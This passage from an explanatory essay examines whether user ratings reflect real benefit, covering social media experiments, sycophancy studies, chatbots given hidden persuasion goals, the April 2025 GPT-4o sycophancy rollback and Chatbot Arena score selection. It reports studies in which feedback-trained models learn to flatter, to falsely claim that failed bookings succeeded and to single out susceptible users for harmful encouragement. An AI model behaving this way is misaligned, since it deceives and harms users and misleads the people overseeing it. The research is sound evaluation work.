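In a much larger experiment around the 2024 US election, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary rankings or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives to real Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. One alternative added news from reliable and politically varied sources, while another promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage.

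Taken together, the alternatives made people slightly less hostile to the other party. When people rated their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years, on average, over recent decades. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), produced a similar change of 2.1 points.

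However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). The feed with added news had one of the largest effects on hostility, but it also lowered reported experience the most, by 0.068. A company that relied on its users' reports would have dropped it. The added news may have displaced posts that people enjoyed. User reports aren't enough to decide how much enjoyment a company should take from its users for the sake of a calmer country, because they measure users' experience but not the effect on the country.

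The trade-off may also be avoidable. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility about as much as the news did, without a statistically significant drop in users' reported experience. With the changes, people spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 20 seconds more on X.

None of this had a detectable effect on people's well-being. But Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

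### What happens to people who leave

Researchers can measure a platform's effect on welfare more directly by paying some people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They reported higher well-being and were less polarized, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and put a lower price on access to it. Some had apparently overestimated how much it benefited them before they left.

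Facebook's owner, Meta, later worked with outside academics on a study about 20 times larger than any before it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid about a quarter of the users to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups took a break, participants could not easily guess which result the researchers hoped for.

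At the end, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Those who had left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The difference for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. In the same data, the usual non-experimental methods gave estimates of the effect that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

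### Small effects and the choice to stay

Defenders of the platforms can fairly call these effects small. By the researchers' own comparison, the average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook did. Changing a feed has even less effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being.

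Users also choose to stay, which is some evidence that they get something out of it. People in the 2018 experiment still valued Facebook highly after a month away. In an earlier abstract of that study, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues wrote that the prices people put on Facebook still implied substantial benefits to consumers.

The small effects are evidence against the more dramatic claims about social media, but they are hard to interpret. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so the study mostly compared Instagram with those apps. The benefit of leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25, according to analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

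Small effects are also difficult to detect. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs 16/0.05², or 6,400, people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Few developers will run a trial of that size on an assistant. One platform advised the workshop that "a narrow scope works", and said that it is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but quite difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being. Likewise, an evaluator of an assistant that gives debt advice would do better to measure missed payments than happiness.

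The argument from choice has a more basic weakness, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, demonstrated with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked how much money the students would want in return for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Then they asked the same question on the assumption that everyone else taking part at their university was being asked to give it up too. Finally, they asked what the students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants to leave together, themselves included. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers could later act on their answers with real money. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for current users:

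| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The same people who wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone would have paid $24 to have it removed for everyone. The two answers are consistent, because someone who leaves alone misses whatever their friends are doing there. The $55 therefore includes compensation for being left out, a harm that TikTok itself creates. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use something because others use it, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to remove them, and user ratings would leave out their views.

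The researchers also asked about map apps, to check whether students just enjoyed saying that they dislike big technology companies. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without map apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where slightly fewer than half of users put a negative value on the platform. Even the TikTok answers aren't quite consistent, since about 60% of its users would have paid for everyone to leave for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a shared month off is more attractive than a permanent ban. According to an earlier version of the study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), the joint departure would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at a university signed up, and students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it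 more likely gave the platform an even lower value, however, so doubt about the plan doesn't seem to explain the negative values. Older adults may well feel differently than these students.

Continued use is weak evidence that products like these are good for people. The experiments that paid people to leave don't settle the question either, because each participant left while most of their friends stayed. Participants may have felt better for being off the platform and worse for missing out, in which case the small measured effect is the difference between the two.

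People can be caught in a trap even if they are perfectly rational and have no impulsive self. They could sincerely say in a survey that Instagram is worth their time, given that everyone they know is on it, and more careful reflection wouldn't change their answer.

Competition could create a similar trap for users of an AI assistant, even though most people talk to one in private and so have less reason to fear missing out on their friends' conversations. Suppose an assistant polishes job applications. Each applicant who uses it gets more interviews and gives it five stars. Once everybody uses it, the letters all look equally good, and applicants have the same chances as before but have spent an extra evening working on their applications. A trial that gave the assistant to a random half of applicants would show that it helped them, partly because they took interviews from the other half.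 To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare whole job markets with and without the assistant, or ask applicants whether they would prefer that nobody had it.

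## Chatbots that users rate highly while being poorly advised

Most studies of user ratings have to estimate how good the rated service was. In a few recent experiments, researchers avoided this by deciding in advance how a chatbot would behave. They told it, for example, to take the user's side whatever had happened, or to push one investment fund over another. Then they asked users to rate it and checked whether the ratings reflected the instructions.

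### How often models take the user's side

Before running their experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They picked posts where readers had voted that the poster was.

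The models affirmed users' actions more often than people did, and the reported 49% gap seems to be in percentage points. For the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead describes a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user, which would be a smaller difference. The models also endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful actions and sided with the poster in 51% of the quarrels.

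The rates for general requests and harmful actions leave out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests took a clear side, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the omitted replies in various ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

The 51% in the forum result could reflect poor judgment as much as flattery. The researchers asked each model only for a verdict, and readers had blamed the poster in every case, so a model answering at random would have sided with the poster half the time. Testing the models on posts where readers had sided with the poster would help, because a flattering model would agree with nearly all of those verdicts, while one answering at random would agree with only half.

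In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that questioned the comparison with people. Meng's main objection is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not show how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a friend who heard about the dinner might well have told the woman that her sister deserved it.

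In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI in several roles and expect different amounts of agreement in each. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether people close to the user would have behaved more like the chatbots.

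Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do. It has little bearing on ratings, though, because a chatbot that flattered as much as a friend does could still earn a higher score for the flattery.

### What flattery did to judgment and to ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum. Readers there had blamed the person, but the model GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum.

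The third was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 800 people each discussed their own conflicts with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares the answers of people who got the flattering version with those of people who got the critical one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

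| What participants reported | Difference in points | 95% interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | +9% |
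| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | +13% |

An evaluator who chose between the two versions by any of the last four rows would have picked the flattering one.

The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined quarrels. Flattery made participants feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and it made them 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

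The flattering advice may not have been worse for everyone who got it. In the live conversations, the chatbot's verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the flattering chatbot was right and may have deserved its higher rating. Being willing to apologize isn't always good either, since someone who refuses to lend money to a brother who gambles, for example, does not owe him an apology.

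The experiments with imagined quarrels provide stronger evidence here, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong and participants still rated the flattering replies higher. But these participants had nothing at stake, unlike those in the live conversations. Neither kind of experiment followed people to see whether they apologized in real life. Ratings from real use suggest a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?*, which covers 1.5 million Claude conversations, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked undermining their own judgment.

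The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so it's unclear how much of the gap in ratings came from people liking flattery and how much from their disliking criticism. The difference matters to developers because, if people mainly dislike being criticized, an assistant that asked the woman how the dinner had looked to her sister might get nearly the same rating as a flattering one.

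### Asking users about the chatbot's morals

Cheng and colleagues asked users to rate chatbots on ethics as well as on "quality," which is a vaguer term, and both ratings favored the flattering chatbot. The moral trust score in their preprint combines six questions about whether the chatbot is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine and has integrity and goodwill. In the live conversations, flattery raised this score by 0.45 points, almost exactly as much as it raised rated quality.

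If the chatbot tells the woman that she acted fairly and she believes it, the chatbot seems truthful to her. To notice that it was flattering her, she would first have to suspect that she was in the wrong, and the flattery makes that less likely.

Participants described the flattering chatbot with words such as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often for it as for the other chatbot. In the second experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

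Moral trust also depends on who people think wrote the advice. In the same experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Believing that the author was human raised moral trust by 1.09 points, while flattery raised it by 0.68. Yet flattery influenced people's judgment of the quarrel about equally under either label, so trusting an AI's morals less did not protect people from its influence.

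Flattery may raise moral trust less when a chatbot's tone is warm. The first experiment with imagined quarrels varied both the tone and the content of the replies. Assuming the analysis was set up in the usual way, its estimates imply that flattery raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply sounded machine-like and by 0.04 when it sounded warm. The difference between those effects was barely statistically significant. If the difference is real, a chatbot can criticize people kindly and keep their moral trust. But tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore raise a critical chatbot's moral trust score by making it friendlier, without improving its advice.

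### A chatbot that changes moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would react differently to a chatbot that was trying to change their moral views. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the situation again.

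In four of the conversations, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It was instructed not to reveal this aim. In the other four, a control chatbot discussed harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

The persuasion worked. In the main comparison, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, while ratings in the control conversations stayed the same. The changes were still there two weeks later, but by then high ratings in the control conversations had also drifted down, so it is less certain that the arguments for leniency had a lasting effect.

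The chatbot's persuasion was objectionable because it hid its aim and chose its side based on the participant's number rather than the merits of the case. Moral persuasion isn't harmful in itself, and the chatbot may have raised good points about the manager. Participants' ratings didn't clearly reflect the hidden aim or the arbitrary choice of side. They liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the control (t(52) = 1.586, p = 0.119) and found the two about equally convincing (p = 0.434). Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence.

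The data do not establish that people liked the two chatbots equally. As with the preventable deaths among satisfied patients, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no difference. Dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the size of the observed gap:

d = 1.586 / √53 ≈ 0.22

The gap is measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores. The 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.49, so the results are consistent with both no difference and a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. If the true gap were 0.22, a study with 53 people would fail to detect it about two times in three.

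To show that people like two chatbots equally, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap in ratings still counts as equal, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. If the limit is 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, a study like this one needs about 215 participants to have a good chance of doing so.

More participants would not solve every problem with the comparison, because the two chatbots also discussed different topics, and many people would rather talk about dogs than about corrupt managers. The persuasive chatbot may have had a more likable manner but lost that advantage because of its topic. People can also notice persuasion without disliking it, since some enjoy an argument. Still, anyone who looked only at these ratings would have seen no clear warning that one of the chatbots was covertly changing people's moral judgments.

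### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In a much larger experiment, the researchers already knew the answer to a question they asked users. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional food supplements.

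About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. One version had instructions not to deceive people or invent facts, and the other to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Afterward, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was that the chatbot's "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself." This was false for both versions, since each had a hidden goal. Each pair of averages below lists the version without instructions to manipulate first and the manipulative version second.

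| Statement about the chatbot | Health | Finance | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was helpful | 2.71 / 3.16 | 3.90 / 4.06 | 4.25 / 4.24 |
| It was knowledgeable | 2.78 / 3.32 | 4.06 / 4.21 | 4.32 / 4.36 |
| It was balanced and objective | 2.48 / 2.64 | 3.56 / 3.47 | 3.70 / 3.50 |
| Its main priority was my best decision | 2.73 / 2.99 | 3.80 / 3.82 | 3.64 / 3.50 |

In finance, participants leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot put their interests first, even as it changed their minds. Among those who initially preferred the fund it argued against, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative version and 62% after talking to the other version, but only 35% switched with the cards.

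The health results give some support for using ratings. Participants correctly leaned toward saying the health chatbot was not balanced and did not put them first, and they rated it well below the chatbots in the other two areas. But they also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safety limits on health topics may have made it stick to its script. Participants may therefore have rated it lower because it was dull, rather than because it had a hidden goal.

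Of the two health versions, the manipulative one scored higher on every favorable statement, including ones about balance and putting the user first. It also won over 55% of the people who had preferred the other supplement, compared with 41% for the version without instructions to manipulate. If participants had been reacting to manipulation, they should have rated the manipulative version lower.

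In policy, the specific questions detected manipulation better than the general question about helpfulness. An AI judge, which was reliable on clear cases but much less so on borderline ones, found manipulative tactics in 30% of the manipulative version's replies and 9% of the other version's. Participants rated both versions equally helpful, but rated the manipulative one 0.20 points lower for balance and 0.14 points lower for putting them first. With about 1,190 people in each group, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. An evaluator with room for only one survey question might therefore learn more by asking about balance than about helpfulness.

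The drops were small, however. Even when the chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, the average participant still leaned toward calling it balanced. In finance, the balance score fell by 0.09, which could easily be due to chance, and in health it rose.

Every chatbot in the experiment had a hidden goal, so the results can't show how an honest one would have scored. An honest chatbot might have received 4.8 for putting users first, in which case 3.8 would have been a useful warning. Including one in a replication would make users' ratings much easier to interpret, because they could be compared with ratings of a chatbot that does put users first.

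### Moral arguments that readers admire

Readers who have no stake in a conflict also tend to rate AI's moral reasoning highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4, without saying which were which. Participants rated the AI's reasoning better in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy it seemed.

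In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

Flattery can't easily explain these results, because the readers were judging advice about other people's problems. The ratings are good evidence that the models can write moral arguments that ordinary readers find thoughtful. Some may really be better than the human arguments, particularly if the people wrote quickly and without training.

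A moral argument can be unsound even if readers approve of it. Moral advice is close to a credence good, which is something whose quality people can't judge even after using it. Someone who puts a parent in a care home, for example, may never find out whether it was wrong. Readers have to rely on their own moral views and on how careful the writing seems, and language models are good at writing prose that seems careful.

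A model that reasons well about ethics may still behave badly with its own users. Readers rated GPT-4o's advice above a professional ethicist's, but those ratings would not have revealed that the model took the wrongdoer's side in all four quarrels that Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments with imagined conflicts.

### Users who notice flattery

Some users notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users complained about replies that opened by praising the question, and one described wanting to scream at the chatbot to just answer.

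Some users ran their own tests. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them regardless of merit. Others pretended to be a different person, asked another company's model the same question, or rephrased their question to look for contradictions. An evaluator could borrow all of these sensible checks, but a user who clicks thumbs-up a few seconds after a reply has probably not tried any of them.

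The Reddit posts show that some people notice flattery, but not how many, because Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit are also hardly typical users. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern.

Flattery can raise a chatbot's average rating even when many users dislike being flattered. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, flattery raised rated quality by 0.46 points on average. That could happen even if one in five participants had rated the flattering chatbot a full point lower, provided the others had rated it about 0.8 points higher. An evaluator who looks only at the average would miss those dissatisfied users, so it's worth reading the comments that come with low ratings.

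Users may also notice praise, such as "Beautiful question," more easily than bias. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced people's trust when the chatbot was also very friendly. It is much harder to notice that a calm, reasonable reply about a quarrel with a sister has left out her point of view. If a developer responds to complaints by removing the compliments, ratings may rise while the chatbot keeps taking the user's side in every quarrel.

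Noshin and colleagues found that some users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation want affirmation and say it helps them, and they argue against removing it altogether. A reply that comforts a lonely person may deserve its high rating. But other users on the forum worried that these same people were the most likely to become dependent on the chatbot, and someone who was becoming dependent might rate the reply just as highly.

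## What happens when the score becomes the target

A satisfaction score that starts out as fair evidence can become poor evidence once people try to raise it. This is Goodhart's law. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers make a score the target when they train a model to raise it or release whichever version scores highest. Hospitals face similar pressure when their income depends on patient surveys.

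### Why the cheapest improvement wins

In the simple model of a rating, visible benefit (v) and pleasantness (p) both raise the rating R, but only v raises the outcome Q. Suppose a team has 12 weeks to improve its assistant. Raising v by one point takes four weeks of work, such as correcting what the assistant knows about leases, while raising p by one point takes a week of adjusting its tone.

| How the team spends 12 weeks | Change in rating R | Change in outcome Q |
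|---|---|---|
| All on visible benefit | +3 | +3 |
| Half on each | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| All on pleasantness | +12 | 0 |

A team that wants the highest R will choose the last row, which leaves users no better off. If the extra pleasantness comes from agreeing with users, Q may even fall.

Before anyone tried to raise the score, the highest-rated assistants may well have been the most useful, because they differed mostly in v. An evaluator could have checked this, found a strong correlation between ratings and usefulness, and reasonably trusted the ratings. The correlation would have weakened once teams began to compete on them.

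In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If flattery is the easiest way to raise the score, training can produce it even if nobody on the team intended it or thought of it. Using the score as a target does little harm when the easiest way to raise it is to fix real faults.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for flattering people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2, 2025, and explains in more detail how the update got through the company's checks.

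OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

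OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Flattery can raise ratings |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

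The company also ran safety tests, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Despite the testers' doubts, it released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that "this was the wrong call."

Other evidence should have outweighed the ratings in that decision. The trial measured thumbs ratings, users' choices between replies and how much people used the model. But the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well in the trial whether it had become more useful or merely more agreeable. The testers' opinions were vaguer, but the model had not been trained to please the testers.

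OpenAI could have delayed the update while it investigated, though a company that stopped every update because someone found its tone slightly off would release very little. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions a set of quarrels in which outside readers had blamed the user, and counted how often each version sided with the user. If the update had raised that rate from 50% to 65%, about 180 quarrels per version would usually have been enough to detect the change.

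OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users' ratings had helped to create the problem, but user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend and may have helped to expose it.

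The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. Those changes address the mistake directly. It also promised to let more users try models before release, which could bring in useful complaints but could also produce more of the evidence that had misled it. Finally, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only with harms that users eventually notice.

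### Models that learned which users to mislead

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of training in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

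In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking software failed without their seeing it. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

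Most real people would presumably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by their background descriptions, which in the main experiment implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions implied neither trait.

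A hypothetical example shows why training would adapt a model's behavior to such a small group. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 20% approve of harmful encouragement, while the figures are reversed for the susceptible 2%.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.2% |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.0% |

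The model can gain 1.2 points over honest advice by treating the susceptible users differently, so training that keeps pushing for a higher average favors doing so. An evaluator might miss this and think the ratings reward honesty, because honest advice scores far higher than encouraging everyone.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also tried making up to 75% of the training data examples of safe behavior. The therapy chatbot kept encouraging harm but scored better on the tests. An evaluator who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

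Another remedy, having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiments don't show how many real people would reward harmful replies. They concede that the setting in which users felt better after taking harmful advice was unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards. But the researchers cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged the answers. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead those people about whether the answers were correct.

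Real-world evidence from the later GPT-4o update suggests that thumbs ratings can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but OpenAI did not report whether the model singled out susceptible users. The company found that memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory can hold the kind of personal background that the simulated chatbot used to choose its targets, so evaluators should test an assistant both with realistic user histories and with no history.

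### Picking a winner in Chatbot Arena

A developer can also exploit a score without training on it, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models in Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of versions they didn't release. Most of Singh's team work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

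Part of the advantage is luck. As a test, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from this noise if it publishes only its best score.

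The benefit of choosing the best of several versions depends on the number of votes. The margins of error in that test were about 21 points either way, which implies that the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. That is a modest lead, equivalent to winning about 53% of decided votes against an equal model. LMArena calculates a gain of only 11 points from choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive.

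Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena rightly objects that such figures depend on how different the researchers assume the versions are.

New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because visitors prefer the model for a poor reason. LMArena argues that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements," which is true only if anything that wins more votes counts as an improvement.

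A special chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and it fell to fifth when the Arena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference."

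The two versions may have differed in more than style. Scores in that part of the ranking were also close together, so a drop of 30 places sounds worse than it was. But the second-place ranking was still misleading for someone choosing an assistant, because it belonged to a different version from the one they would get.

Companies can also train on conversations from the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from these conversations. They compared each copy with another small model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena conversations did not make the model more knowledgeable.

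LMArena points out that an AI judge scored ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena visitors would have preferred the trained copies. The researchers relied on ArenaHard because its rankings correlated at 98.6% with the Arena's. By Goodhart's law, that correlation may not hold for a model trained to do well on such questions. Some of the gain may also have been real, since a model can get better at conversation without knowing more facts.

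The Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy dated April 30, 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions. The operator now marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through the Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release that same model. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but a developer may still tune the model it releases to win votes.

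### Hospital payments and the pain questions

US hospitals' income has depended partly on satisfaction scores for years. Medicare withholds 2% of participating hospitals' basic payments and redistributes the money according to several measures of quality, including a patient survey. Until the 2018 program year, these measures included patients' answers about pain. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, one question was "How often was your pain well controlled?"

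Doctors' organizations and members of Congress feared that hospitals would prescribe more opioids to get better answers to survey questions about pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, removed those questions from the payment formula. CMS (2016) said it knew of no studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing and was acting "in an abundance of caution." It replaced the questions with ones about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain. CMS (2018) then decided to drop those too, again to avoid encouraging overprescribing.

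The available research does not show that prescribing more opioids raised satisfaction scores. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* describes a study of 47 Michigan hospitals, which found that hospitals whose surgical patients obtained more opioids in the 30 days after going home did not get better pain scores. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found no change in satisfaction after one institution cut its prescribing. Only 25 of their 113 patients had surgery after the cut, so the study had about a 40% chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation.

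These studies examined whether prescribing more opioids raised scores, not whether the payments led doctors to prescribe more. Doctors who believed opioids would improve their hospital's scores might have prescribed them even if they were mistaken. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians said that linking payment to patients' answers had encouraged inappropriate opioid use. Their accounts are evidence that they felt pressure, but not of how many extra prescriptions it caused. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare prescribing before and after the payment rule changed, ideally using hospitals the change didn't affect as a comparison group.

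Medicare still bases part of its hospital payments on the survey. HCAHPS Online's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) lists six survey measures for the 2027 to 2029 program years, including communication, cleanliness and quiet, but not pain. Each counts only the share of patients who choose the most positive answer. A hospital gets credit if better care changes a patient's answer from "usually" to "always", but not from "never" to "usually". A hospital that wanted to raise its score with little effort might therefore concentrate on patients who were already fairly satisfied.

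### Choosing which scores count

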